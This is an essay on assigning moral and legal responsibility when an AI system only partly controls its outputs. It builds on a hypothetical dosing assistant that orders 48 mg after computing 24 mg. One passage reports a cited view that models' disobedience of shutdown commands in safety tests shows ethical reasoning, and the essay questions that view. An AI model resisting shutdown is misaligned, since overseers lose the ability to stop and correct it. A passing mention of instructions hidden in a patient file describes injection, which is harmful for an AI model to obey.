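# Assigning responsibility for harm when an AI system only partly controls its outputs

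## What has to be decided, and the concepts needed

People usually blame someone less for a harm, or not at all, if that person could not have avoided it. The same issue now arises with artificial intelligence (AI) systems, especially language models, which are programs that produce text and can use it to operate other software. A language model can produce a harmful output that it could not reliably have avoided, and outsiders often cannot tell how much control it had. Assigning responsibility for such a harm requires working out what the system could have done, whether it makes sense to blame a machine at all, and what the people who built and used it did wrong. Most of the vocabulary comes from philosophers and criminal lawyers, who have long worked on the human version of the problem.

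In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses a dosing assistant that runs on a language model. A doctor has prescribed a drug at 0.4 mg per kilogram, the patient weighs 60 kg, and a nurse asks the assistant to work out the dose and enter the order. The assistant first writes out its working, which the nurse does not see, and gets 24 mg (0.4 × 60). It then writes an order for 48 mg. The nurse gives 48 mg, and the overdose injures the patient.

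Apart from the system, the case involves a developer (the company that built the assistant), a deployer (the hospital that put it to work) and a user (the nurse who gave it the request). Whoever has to judge it faces these questions, in this order:

1. Is the assistant the kind of thing that anyone can blame, whatever it did?
2. What would count as being unable to write 24 mg, as opposed to being able to and failing?
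3. What do tests of the assistant's behaviour, its records and its internal computations reveal about the control it had over this order?
4. What should the judge conclude if nobody can examine those things, or if the examination settles nothing?
5. Were the developer, the hospital or the nurse at fault, and for what exactly?

How much control the assistant had matters even if a machine can't sensibly be blamed, because the developer's blame depends partly on what they knew about that control. A developer who knew that the assistant sometimes ordered a different dose from the one it had computed is much more blameworthy than one who had tested for that and found nothing. There may also be nobody who meets the conditions for blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

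### How a language model produces an output

A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often billions of them. It works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or groups of digits. Developers train it by running it on huge amounts of text and adjusting the numbers so that it predicts the next token better. They then train it further by rewarding outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly. Nobody has to write a rule such as "copy the dose from the working into the order". If the finished assistant nearly always copies the dose, it does so because of its training, and no line of code guarantees that it will. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) call such systems under-specified because they reach their goals without explicit instructions, which makes their outputs less certain than those of ordinary software.

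At each step, the trained model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Separate software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw (sampling), adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Suppose that, where the figure belongs, the model gives "24" a probability of 97% and "48" a probability of 3%. Then about three in a hundred orders like this one will be wrong, and nobody can predict which. Now suppose that something in this patient's record, perhaps an old prescription for 48 mg, raises the probability of "48" to 90%. The assistant will then get this patient's order wrong nearly every time, though it may get almost every other patient's right. The error looks the same on the patient's chart in both cases, but if the hospital switched off the random draw and always took the most probable token, it would eliminate the first error and make the second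 happen every time.

Both are examples of partial control, meaning that the system can steer an output in some circumstances or to some degree, but not reliably in the circumstances where the harm occurred.

The working that the assistant wrote before the order is a reasoning trace, text in which a model works through a problem before its final answer. The model produces the trace token by token, like all its output, and then computes the order from text that includes the trace. As a result, "24" in the trace normally makes "24" in the order far more probable, but not certain. The trace also does not record the computations inside the model, so a correct trace is weaker evidence about what produced the order than it may seem.

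The assistant affects the patient through a tool, meaning that the model writes text in a fixed format and the hospital's prescribing software carries it out. In a conversation, a model may write a wrong figure and correct it in the next sentence, but an order takes effect once the software accepts it. Porter and colleagues note that language models with access to tools can pursue complex goals over long periods without supervision at each step, so one wrong token may have many consequences before a person checks.

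The nurse on the ward can see very little of this. The nurse sees one number, sampled from those the system could have produced, and cannot tell how probable the others were. Most computer users are in a similar position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), they see only part of what the machine computes and mostly do not know how it does so.

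### The senses of "responsible"

"The assistant was responsible for the overdose" can mean several things, so people who disagree about it may not be disagreeing about the same claim. Porter and colleagues sort the meanings using a scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causal responsibility is the broadest kind. An actor is causally responsible for an outcome if it was one of the causes, even a minor one. Porter and colleagues suggest the NESS test, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The assistant's order, the nurse's injection and the lack of an upper dose limit in the prescribing software would together suffice for the overdose, but no two of them would. All three are therefore causes, though the test doesn't determine which matters most.

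A real case with the same structure is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine of the 1980s that massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and exaggerated claims of reliability among the causes. One operator had grown so used to cryptic error messages, most of them unrelated to patient safety, that she tended to ignore them. Leveson and Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person.

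The moral senses go beyond causation. An act is attributable to an agent when it expresses the agent's own values or commitments, and so discloses something about what the agent is like. That is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* summarises the philosopher Gary Watson, who contrasts attributability with accountability. An agent is accountable when others may fairly hold it to a demand and respond to its failure with resentment, punishment or a call for an apology. (Porter and colleagues use "attributability" more strictly, for an outcome that an actor voluntarily brought about and could have foreseen.)

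Answerability lies somewhere between these. Angela Smith (2012) argues in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* that an agent is answerable for whatever others could intelligibly ask it to justify. It makes sense to ask a man to justify his contempt for a colleague, but not his height. Smith was replying to Shoemaker (2011), who had argued, in an article with the same main title, that attributability, answerability and accountability are three distinct kinds of responsibility. She thinks answerability is the only kind, and that accountability is answerability where someone has broken an obligation to others. A judge of the dosing case doesn't have to settle this dispute but has to say which claim is at issue, because an engineer at the developer may owe the patient's family an explanation without deserving their resentment.

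Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, uses "answerability" in a wider sense, for the first stage of holding someone responsible. If I drive into your parked car, you may expect an explanation from me even if the collision was a pure accident. My explanation may stop you from moving on to blame, which Duff calls liability. On Smith's account, by contrast, I answer only for things that reflect my judgement about reasons.

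Legal liability is exposure to a legal sanction, either punishment or the payment of compensation. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a crime ordinarily requires both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness. Injured people often sue under the tort of negligence, for which Porter and colleagues list different elements: the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach caused the harm, and the harm falls within the scope of the duty. They also point out that no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, so only people and organisations can be liable.

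A person can be legally liable without being morally at fault. Under some strict liability offences, a court may convict someone who neither knew nor could have known the crucial facts, which Duff thinks is unjust. He also describes a middle course, in which the accused can escape conviction by disproving fault. Under Britain's Food Safety Act 1990, for example, a shopkeeper who has sold unsafe food can do this by proving that she took all reasonable precautions. Who bears the burden of proof will matter a good deal when evidence about an AI system's control over its outputs is missing.

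### The conditions of blame

Philosophers usually recognise two conditions for praising or blaming someone for an act, according to *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The control condition requires that the person had an adequate degree of control over the act. The knowledge condition concerns what the person was aware of, or should have been. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces both conditions to Aristotle. Some philosophers regard knowledge as part of control.

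Duff gives the example of a visitor who knocks over a valuable vase in a hallway. If a running child pushed the visitor into it, the visitor lacked control. If the owner had just put the vase behind a door that the visitor then opened, the visitor lacked knowledge, and nobody could have expected them to know it was there. In both cases the visitor is a cause of the breakage but is not to blame for it.

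The conditions apply to each party in the dosing case separately. The nurse controlled the syringe, so her responsibility depends on whether she realised, or should have realised, that 48 mg was too much for a 60 kg patient. For the assistant, the difficulty is mostly about control. The right figure was in its trace, whether or not that amounts to knowing it, but it is uncertain whether the assistant could have put that figure in the order. Philosophers disagree about what control consists in, but Duff's discussion of punishment supplies a usable standard for fault. Someone is culpable if they had the ability and a fair opportunity to avoid the outcome and did not use them. Someone who lacked the ability in the circumstances suffered from an incapacity.

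In practice, courts rarely establish these conditions directly. Hart observes in *Legal Responsibility and Excuses* that the law most easily states them as a list of things that defeat liability, such as being unconscious or mistaken about the physical consequences of one's movements. This works for adults because everyone presumes they have ordinary capacities until something suggests otherwise. Porter and colleagues likewise assume these capacities in the people to whom they apply their scheme. There is no comparable agreement about what to presume of a language model.

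### Justification, excuse and exemption

Someone who damages your parked car may have a justification, an excuse or an exemption. She has a justification if she steered into it because that was the only way to miss a boy who had run into the road, since hitting the car was then the right thing to do. She has an excuse if the steering failed suddenly in a car she had maintained conscientiously. In that case there was no good reason to hit your car, but she was not at fault. Both examples are Duff's. A three-year-old who drags a stone along the door has an exemption. Nobody can reasonably demand better of a child that age, so the child is not a fit target of blame, whatever it did. An excuse concerns one act and leaves the person open to blame for others, whereas an exemption concerns what kind of being acted. This contrast grew out of P. F. Strawson's work on resentment and similar attitudes.

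Duff adds a separate reply, which is to deny responsibility altogether. A driver left unconscious by an unforeseeable fit could give this reply, because the collision was not something she did. A wrong token might be closer to the unconscious driver's collision than to a driver's error, which is one reason the mechanism matters.

An excuse can also fail because of something that happened earlier. If the driver never had her car checked, she could not have avoided the collision once the steering failed, but you may still blame her for the neglect. Philosophers call it tracing when they locate the fault in an earlier choice that led to the later lack of control. Some defences have nothing to do with blame. Baron's example in *Excuses, Excuses* is diplomatic immunity, which protects a person without clearing them. Similarly, the fact that no court can try the dosing assistant does not show that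 it is blameless.

J. L. Austin's *A Plea for Excuses* (1956–57), the classic study of excuses, points out that few of them clear anyone completely. If I break your dish, clumsiness may be my best defence, but it is still a criticism of me. Whether people accept an excuse also depends on what is at stake. "I didn't see it" will do for treading on a snail but not for treading on a baby. Austin divides action into stages, including gathering information, appreciating the situation, planning and carrying out the plan, and different excuses apply to different stages. If the trace is reliable, the dosing assistant's arithmetic was sound and the failure occurred at the carrying-out stage.

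Austin's longest example comes from a hospital too. In 1874 an English court tried an asylum attendant named Finney for manslaughter. He had told a patient, Thomas Watkins, to get out of the bath. A new attendant then distracted him with a question, and when he reached for the tap to run clean water, he turned on the hot tap by mistake and scalded Watkins to death. The judge told the jury that only gross negligence would make Finney guilty, and they acquitted him. Austin complains that counsel and judge used "accident", "mistake" and "inadvertence" interchangeably, and never made clear whether they were excusing Finney's turning the wrong tap, his belief that Watkins had got out, or the death.

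The same confusion can arise in the dosing case. Writing 48, accepting the order without a dose check and giving the injection are separate events, each with its own candidates for blame and possible excuses. Austin also says that "fact is richer than diction", and so warns against expecting simple labels to fit complicated cases.

Two approaches to judging control differ in how far they trust labels. A fact-bound approach relies on evidence about the particular system, output and circumstances, while a status-based approach relies only on a category, such as a diagnosis or being a machine.

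## Whether the system itself can be blamed, and what can be done if it cannot

Only something that people can sensibly blame needs an excuse. If blaming the dosing assistant makes no more sense than blaming the syringe, the assistant has no guilt that its inability to write 24 mg could excuse. The inability would still matter for what the hospital should do next.

### Resentment and the objective attitude

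P. F. Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), which is behind the contrast between excuse and exemption, starts from how people react to one another. If a man treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you won't resent him in the same way. Strawson calls resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings "reactive attitudes", meaning reactions to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show. Onlookers feel indignation on the victim's behalf, and wrongdoers feel guilt. All of these rest on a demand that people show each other a certain regard.

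Someone who offers an excuse such as "He was pushed" is claiming that the man met this demand, while someone who offers an exemption such as "He's only a child" is asking you to drop it. Strawson puts pleas such as "He wasn't himself" between the two, which might be said of someone acting under post-hypnotic suggestion. If an attacker hid an instruction in a patient's file that made the dosing assistant order the wrong drug, the assistant would be in a roughly similar position.

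Someone who accepts an exemption takes what Strawson calls the objective attitude, and sees the other person as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". This attitude can include fear, pity and some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. You can fight such a person or talk to him, but you can only pretend to quarrel or reason with him. The objective attitude can mix with the ordinary one, which does include resentment and gratitude. People also sometimes take the objective attitude toward normal adults, for reasons of policy or to escape the strain of involvement.

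Strawson argues that people exempt someone from blame because he is incapable of ordinary adult relationships, as when his picture of reality is pure fantasy, and not because they think prior causes determined his behaviour. If determinism is true, it is true of everyone, so it can't explain why people treat the deranged differently from the sane. Strawson was writing about human beings, but his point also applies to language models. "It is only a mathematical function" is a poor reason to exempt a model, since a similarly deflating description fits a brain. Anyone who wants to exempt the model has to identify something it lacks that relationships of mutual demand require.

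### The case for exempting present systems

According to Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, only an agent that can commit itself to a course of action is morally responsible. On this account, commitment requires two things the system may lack, intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard its actions as its own. Intentionality means being about something. If you think there is a dog in the yard, your thought is about a dog, it has that meaning for you, and you are mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer's reading of 22 °C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the figure is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake. Keshet classes the outputs of language models with the thermometer's reading, which would make the order for 48 mg a malfunction too.

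The paper's title refers to the random draw that picks each token. Keshet argues that randomness makes an output harder to predict without giving it an author, which seems right. But the draw matters less to the argument than the title suggests. If the hospital switched it off, Keshet would still deny that the assistant chose anything, because the argument depends mainly on the claim that nothing in the model means anything to the model.

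Keshet's support for that claim is uneven. Keshet argues that training rewards the model for predicting the next token in human text, so it learns regularities of language use but not meanings, and that developers do not sample from the model during training. This omits the later stage of training, in which an assistant's rewards may depend directly on whether its doses were right. That stage doesn't prove that the model understands what a dose is, but it weakens one reason for saying that it can't. Keshet also says that statistical correlations govern the model's behaviour "rather than reasons-responsive control". Reasons-responsiveness is the disposition to recognise reasons for acting differently and to act on them, and a mechanism built from statistics might or might not have it. Keshet's example is a model that asserts in one context that people ought to keep promises and defends breaking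 them in another, with no capacity to reconcile the two. How often models do this is an empirical question, and people do it too.

An AI system may also be exempt from blame because it cannot feel. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, defines a morally responsible being as one at whom others may justifiably direct anger, praise or punishment. The chapter argues that these reactions are pointless if they can't affect their target physically or mentally. On this view, the capacity to be affected is necessary for responsibility, but it isn't sufficient, since dogs can feel pain and nobody holds a dog responsible for tipping over a vase with its tail. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* makes the related point that even a robot with the right kind of control and knowledge would not seem to qualify as a moral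 agent. Philosophers often propose consciousness as a condition for moral agency, along with autonomy and sensitivity to moral reasons.

The 2025 chapter calls it absurd to hold present machines responsible but does not rule out future ones. In one thought experiment, a scientist spends a month replacing each of your neurons with a microchip that sends the same signals. If you can still feel pain afterwards, silicon does not prevent feeling. But the example assumes that the chips would preserve sensation, which is the point in dispute, and a chip-for-neuron copy of a person has little in common with a language model. A stronger reply to the argument that blame requires feeling is that people resent companies, and courts fine them, although companies have no feelings. Anyone who thinks blame requires feeling must say that blaming a company is either confused or really aimed at the people inside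 it.

Fenoglio (2026) makes a further argument, about social standing, in *Asymmetric Communication*. It draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom making a claim or a promise means taking up a position among people who keep track of one another's commitments. Someone in that position can be challenged or sanctioned, and can lose others' trust in their word. Fenoglio concludes that no evidence about a model's abilities could show that it has undertaken a commitment, because having such a position is not an ability.

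This describes the dosing assistant's situation well. After the overdose, the assistant may write an apology and promise to check every dose twice. Unless the hospital's software stores that text or the developer trains the model on it, the promise will not affect the next patient's order. The assistant also has no money or reputation of its own to lose. But society can grant standing that comes from a social practice, as it did when it allowed companies to make contracts. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could do the same for machines. The argument therefore supports exempting present systems under present arrangements, and it has no bearing on how much control any of them has.

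In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (2023), Courtenage compares a designed machine's control over its choices to that of a victim of covert manipulation, whose choices follow from beliefs and desires that someone else put there. Most people would excuse the victim, so he argues that they should excuse the machine too. The comparison fits a language model imperfectly. A successful manipulator gets the behaviour he wanted, but the developer of the dosing assistant wanted it to write 24, and it didn't. Training produces many dispositions that no designer chose, and Courtenage concedes that a sufficiently abstract design might leave a machine enough freedom to be responsible.

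### The case for treating systems as agents

The main opposing view comes from the philosopher Christian List. Economists explain what a firm does by attributing goals and beliefs to the firm itself. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List argues that if we cannot explain an entity's behaviour without such descriptions, we have a provisional reason to think they are true of it. On this view, an agent is anything that has states representing how things are, has states that set goals, and can act on both. Companies meet these conditions, and so do many AI systems. The dosing assistant arguably does too, because it works out that the dose is 24 mg, has the goal of entering a correct order, and can act through the prescribing software.

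List (2024) also argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that some AI systems have free will in a modest sense. He sets three conditions: the system must be an agent that pursues goals, it must have alternatives to choose from, and its own beliefs and goals must make the difference to what it does. A competent adult who signs a contract meets all three, unlike a sleepwalker who injures someone. List agrees with Keshet that unpredictability contributes nothing to freedom, but disagrees that the underlying machinery can settle whether a system has free will, because human cells are mindless mechanisms too.

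Keshet replies that treating a system as if it had beliefs may help us predict it, but doesn't make those beliefs meaningful to the system. List can answer that successful explanation is evidence of agency even if it isn't what agency consists in, just as the success of physics is evidence that gravity is real. That answer is fair, but it is harder to apply to language models, because they learn from text that agents wrote and might reproduce the way agents talk without having the beliefs that the talk expresses. We could test between the two explanations in cases where they predict different behaviour. Only an assistant that keeps track of the dose, rather than copying familiar patterns, should get it right in a record laid out unlike any in its training.

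List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues that some organised groups bear responsibility that does not reduce to the responsibility of their members, which may account for harm that the members' individual faults don't fully cover. If a company can bear responsibility without a human-like mind, perhaps a machine can too. Courtenage replies that a company's choices depend on those of its members, and a machine has no such members. This difference is real, since when a company is fined, its directors can feel ashamed and change its policy.

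List accepts that being an agent is not enough for blame. Dai's *Beyond Personhood* (2024) quotes three further conditions from List and Philip Pettit's book *Group Agency*: the agent must face a choice between something good and something bad, be able to judge the options, and have the control required to choose between them. Dai doubts that AI systems meet the control condition, because a system that can represent a moral judgement may still be unable to act on it. For example, if the dosing assistant's working favoured 24 but it still output 48, it lacked control over that order. List's standard would then also clear the assistant, but only by excusing it for that order, so it would remain open to blame for orders that it did control. Keshet and Fenoglio would exempt it from blame for all of them.

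*Moral responsibility or obedience* (Boland, 2025) interprets models' apparent disobedience of shutdown commands in safety tests as early evidence of ethical reasoning. Training that rewarded finishing the task could produce the same behaviour, so the behaviour is weak evidence by itself.

In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) takes a middle position. He uses the distinction between attributability, answerability and accountability to argue that people can hold machines responsible in some ways without treating them as full moral agents. For instance, they might demand an explanation from a system or correct it. A critic can object that correcting a machine is just training, which Strawson places under the objective attitude. I think this objection rules out calling machines "accountable", but Tigard's approach still distinguishes errors that a simple yes or no would treat alike.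 An error that appears whenever a record contains an old prescription reflects a stable disposition of the assistant, while a rare random slip reveals much less about it.

The view that present AI systems are exempt from blame looks better supported. The strongest reasons, both of which could change, are that nobody has shown that blame can affect these systems in the relevant way, and that they lack the standing to keep or break a commitment.

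### What still depends on the system's capacity

A system that cannot be blamed can keep injuring patients, so the hospital has to find out what the system can and cannot do. The right remedy, and the human decisions to examine, depend on what the hospital finds.

| Finding about the assistant | Remedy | Human conduct to examine |
|---|---|---|
| It writes the wrong dose in about 3% of orders, at random | Repair: let ordinary software calculate the dose and fill in the order | Whether the developer measured the error rate and told the hospital |
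| It usually copies an old prescription if the record contains one | Restriction: bar it from ordering for such patients until retraining has worked | Whether anyone tested it on records with several doses |
| It gets the dose right when its instructions require a check, and often skips the check otherwise | New instructions, or retraining so that it checks without them | Who wrote the instructions, and what they knew |

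Only the last finding suggests that the assistant had an ability it did not use. That might be grounds for blaming a person, but if the system is exempt from blame, it means that an easy remedy was available, which may count heavily against whoever failed to apply it.

### The available responses

Blame in Strawson's sense presupposes that its target takes part in relationships in which each side makes demands of the other. Punishment usually does too, but the law sometimes relies on fictions. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) consider whether a court could convict an AI system as it convicts a company. They find the idea more coherent than critics suppose, and see possible benefits in officially condemning the harm. But they reject it because changing the law that applies to people and companies would achieve much the same with fewer drawbacks.

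Leaving the machine unpunished may not satisfy the victims. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that people want to punish someone for a serious harm, and that robots will increasingly cause harms for which nobody deserves punishment. One danger is that people will pick a scapegoat, who in the dosing case would probably be the nurse, the person nearest to the patient. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* disputes that autonomous systems necessarily create such gaps, and distinguishes a gap from ignorance of who is at fault. If you step in chewing gum, somebody was to blame for dropping it, even though you will never find them. Similarly, a judge who can't identify a culpable engineer shouldn't conclude that no engineer was at fault.

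List proposes addressing the gap before any harm occurs. Regulators would permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if developers have engineered them to function as moral agents, or if some arrangement transfers liability to another party. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check quality. It adds that transferring liability is a plausible way to fill the gap only where there are independent grounds for holding a group responsible.

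Some responses to harm don't require anyone to be at fault. The philosopher Derk Pereboom, in *Living without Free Will* (2001), denies that anyone deserves blame in the basic sense, and compares detaining dangerous criminals to quarantining people with an infectious disease. Society may restrict carriers to protect others even though they are not at fault, but only as much as safety requires, and it must look after them. By the same reasoning, restricting the dosing assistant requires only evidence that it is dangerous. The restriction should cover every copy of the same version, since a defect in one hospital's copy is likely to be present in the others. The limits on quarantine protect the interests of the person confined, and an AI system may not have interests. But patients who benefit from the assistant do, which is a reason not to withdraw it from tasks it performs safely.

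Hanna Pickard's proposal requires a more capable agent, one that can recognise what it did and change as a result. *Responsibility without Blame* (2011) describes clinicians who treat people with personality disorders. They hold patients responsible for harmful behaviour because the patients have some control over it and need to use that control to get better. But they avoid resentment and contempt, which would damage the treatment. A language model can often correct an error within a conversation when a user points it out, but it carries the correction over to later conversations only if its developer or deployer provides for this through stored text or further training.

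Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, a 2026 document describing the character and values the company hopes to train into it, is close to Pickard's position. Anthropic wants Claude to care about the consequences of its actions, take ownership of its mistakes and try to learn from them, as a mature adult would, without excessive anxiety or self-punishment. The document is evidence of what Anthropic wants, not of what Claude can do. A model trained on it may readily write "that was my mistake" whether or not it had any control over the output. This admission can help a nurse who needs to know that an order is wrong, but a judge shouldn't treat it as a confession.

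Correction requires the fewest assumptions. It works if the harmful output depends on something people can change, such as the instructions, the records the model receives or the model's parameters. People need further tests to check whether they changed the right thing, because an assistant that no longer makes an error on the cases used to retrain it may still make that error on others.

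## Telling incapacity from culpability

The overdose alone does not show whether the dosing assistant was unable to order 24 mg or was able to and failed. Nor does it show whether the nurse was too exhausted to notice the figure or simply did not look. Philosophers have mostly studied this difference in people, and their best-known example is a woman who has one drink too many.

### Weakness and compulsion

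Gary Watson's *Skepticism about Weakness of Will* (1977) describes a woman who takes another drink although it will leave her unfit to meet some of her obligations. If she thinks the drink is worth the risk, she is reckless. If she thinks she ought to stop but drinks anyway, she is weak-willed, or compulsive if the desire is irresistible. People blame a reckless or weak-willed drinker but excuse a compulsive one.

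Watson doubted that the ability to resist could distinguish the weak-willed woman from the compulsive one. An observer knows only that neither woman resisted. Given how weak the first woman's will was that evening, it seems as natural to say that she couldn't have resisted as to say that she could have.

He proposed comparing each woman with other people. Most people acquire certain skills of self-control as they grow up, and expect one another to maintain them. The weak-willed woman falls short of this standard, whereas the compulsive woman has a desire that even normal self-control would not defeat. Hieronymi (2007) points out in *Rational Capacity as a Condition on Blame* that people may therefore blame the weak-willed woman for something she could not have avoided at the time, as long as she could have developed better self-control earlier. This makes it a case of tracing.

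Watson's standard is hard to apply to a language model because there is no agreed population to compare it with. A hospital pharmacist would almost never enter a different dose from the one she had just worked out, but other language models might do so as often as this one when the record contains an old prescription. The assistant would then count as weak compared with the pharmacist and as compelled compared with the other models. Comparing it with similar products may help show whether the developer did competent work, but not what this assistant could have done.

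Some philosophers think the difference lies in why a person acts on a desire, not in whether she can control it. Gorman argues in *What is the Difference between Weakness of Will and Compulsion?* that a compulsive person acts on a desire in order to get rid of it, not because she approves of its object. A student who goes to a party when she meant to revise is only weak-willed, because she gives the party some weight. To apply this to the assistant, a judge would have to know what it wants, if it wants anything, and there is no accepted way to find out. It is easier to establish how the assistant behaves when conditions change, so an account based on control is more useful here.

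### A range of nearby cases

Michael Smith (2004), in *Rational Capacities*, tries to answer Watson without relying on what is normal. He thinks people can rightly blame the weak-willed woman only if she herself could have resisted, and he wants to explain what would make it true that she could have. His main example, which Hieronymi sets out in detail, is a man called John who fails to answer a crucial question in a philosophical argument. In one version, John learns the answer that night by reading papers on the topic. In another, it comes to him on the drive home, and he thinks "Of course!" Smith calls the first Ignorant John and the second Blanking John. Neither gave the answer during the argument, but it seems that Blanking John could have.

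Smith considers and rejects several explanations of this "could":

- *Blanking John might have answered even if the past and the laws of nature had been exactly the same.* Smith thinks nobody should assume this at the outset. The dosing assistant suggests a further problem. If an engineer runs it twice on the same record, it may write 48 the first time and 24 the second because of the random draw, which hardly proves that it had the ability.
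- *Less would have had to change for Blanking John to answer than for Ignorant John.* But suppose Blanking John went blank because an evil scientist had tampered with his brain. Removing the scientist might be a bigger change than giving Ignorant John something to read.
- *Less would have had to change in Blanking John's brain.* Smith's counterexample is Fluky John, who suddenly thinks of the answer and has no idea why. A tiny change in an ignorant man's brain might produce such a fluke, but he would still lack the ability to answer.

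Smith concludes that one possible success is not enough to establish an ability. Blanking John could have answered because he would have answered a range of similar questions, worded differently or asked at other times. The same underlying structure in his brain must also explain all these successes. This requirement rules out someone who has a separate answer stored for each wording.

Nobody can put John back into the conversation, but engineers can test the dosing assistant on variants of the original case. They could change the patient's weight to 61 kg, the prescribed rate to 0.5 mg per kilogram, or the layout of the record. If the assistant orders the computed dose in nearly all of these variants, it probably could have done so in the original case. The requirement of a common structure matters here too, because an assistant that had memorised doses for familiar combinations of weight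 and drug could pass many variants and then fail on an unfamiliar one.

Hieronymi finds this plausible as an account of John's ability but doubts that it justifies blame. Suppose she has a heart attack. In many similar situations her heart would have kept working, and the structure of her cardiovascular system explains why. So in Smith's sense she had the capacity not to have a heart attack, but it wasn't up to her whether she had one. The same is true of Blanking John, who had no way to stop his mind from going blank.

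She also thinks Smith's condition may have the wrong effect on blame. If blame is a sanction, it seems unfair to impose it on someone who couldn't prevent the failure. But if blame is a response to a person's disregard for others, a lasting disregard seems worse than a momentary lapse. Smith's test is nevertheless more likely to excuse a lasting fault, because someone who has it would fail in nearby cases too.

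This dispute matters less for the assistant, since present systems seem exempt from blame anyway. Smith's test can still help establish what the assistant was able to do, even if ability in his sense isn't enough for culpability. If its chance of error was 3% in every case, it had the ability and failed by bad luck. If it nearly always copies an old prescription, it lacked the ability whenever the record contained one.

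### Recognising reasons and acting on them

Smith's test needs care when someone has an ability but never uses it. A nurse might never check doses in ordinary situations, but that doesn't mean she can't. She shows she can by checking them when she has a stronger reason to, such as an inspector on the ward. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza develop this idea in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), which contains the best-known account of reasons-responsiveness.

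They first identify the mechanism that produced the act, such as ordinary deliberation, and hold it fixed while they vary the reasons. They do this because of a type of example devised by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A woman commits a murder while a neuroscientist stands by, ready to make her do it if she shows any sign of changing her mind. She shows none, so he does nothing. She could not have avoided the killing, but she seems as blameworthy as a murderer nobody was watching. An obstacle that played no part in producing an act does not excuse it. If the hospital's software would have rejected any order below 40 mg, but this had no influence on what the assistant wrote, the limit would not excuse the 48.

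The mechanism must also be receptive to reasons, meaning that the person recognises them. Fischer and Ravizza require the person to recognise reasons in a regular pattern, which must include some moral reasons and make sense to an outsider who knows the person's values and beliefs. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, give the example of Eric, who regards a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket. If he didn't regard $1,001 or $2,000 as a reason too, he wouldn't have understood what was wrong with paying $1,000. Similarly, an assistant that flagged 48 mg as too much for this patient but accepted 50 mg would not have recognised the danger of an overdose.

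Fischer and Ravizza set a much lower standard for reactivity, which means acting on the reasons one recognises. The mechanism needs to react to a sufficient reason to do otherwise in only one possible situation, because they think a mechanism that can react to one incentive can react to any.

Finally, the mechanism must be the person's own. People usually come to own it as they grow up, when they learn from experience that their choices affect the world and begin to see themselves as fair targets of other people's reactions. Fischer and Ravizza add this condition for cases where someone has secretly implanted the mechanism. Current language models probably don't meet it, for much the same reasons that exempt them from blame. But the judge can still use receptivity and reactivity alone to describe what a system can do.

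The weakest part of the account is the claim that one reaction is enough. Coates and Swenson describe a depressed woman, Marcia, who promises to collect a friend from the airport and fails to get off the couch. She would have left her apartment for a million dollars, or if it had been on fire. That shows she could still move, but it is poor evidence that she could have got up to keep a promise. Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, also object that a reaction in one extreme situation is not enough. Michael McKenna has suggested requiring more than one reaction, though not as broad a pattern as for receptivity.

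A similar problem arises with the assistant. Suppose it copies every old prescription it finds, except when the record includes a warning in capital letters that 48 mg would kill the patient. It then reacts to one sufficient reason not to copy, but ordinary records don't contain such warnings. Its success with the warning is weak evidence that it could have ordered 24 mg without one.

Brink and Nelkin apply one standard, moderate responsiveness, to both recognising reasons and acting on them. Someone meets it if, when there is sufficient reason to act, she regularly recognises the reason and acts on it. Requiring her to respond every time would be too strict, since nobody who did wrong could then be responsible for it. They deliberately leave "regularly" vague, and suggest counting mainly the situations that present similar obstacles. To decide whether a frightened person could have done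 her duty, for instance, one should look at what she does when facing fears of a similar kind and size. For the assistant, that means testing it on records with equally misleading figures. This seems the best available standard for the dosing case, though the judge will still have to decide how often counts as "regularly".

### Capacity and fair opportunity

The standard of ability and fair opportunity goes back to Hart, who held that punishing people is fair only if, when they acted, they had the normal capacities to obey the law and a fair opportunity to use them. A person can have the capacities without the opportunity, for example if someone is threatening to shoot them.

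Hart separated two questions about negligence. The first is whether the accused failed to take precautions that a reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken. The second is whether he could have taken them, given his actual capacities. If the answer to the first is yes, his conduct fell below the standard, but he is at fault only if the answer to the second is also yes. In the dosing case, an order for 48 mg is below any acceptable standard, but we would still need to know whether the assistant could have met the standard.

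Brink and Nelkin combine Hart's idea with the work on reasons-responsiveness. They divide fair opportunity into three parts, and a failure of any of them can provide an excuse. *Cognitive competence* is the ability to recognise that an act would be wrong, and *volitional competence* is the ability to act on that recognition. Even a fully competent person lacks *situational control* when circumstances deny them a fair chance to avoid doing wrong.

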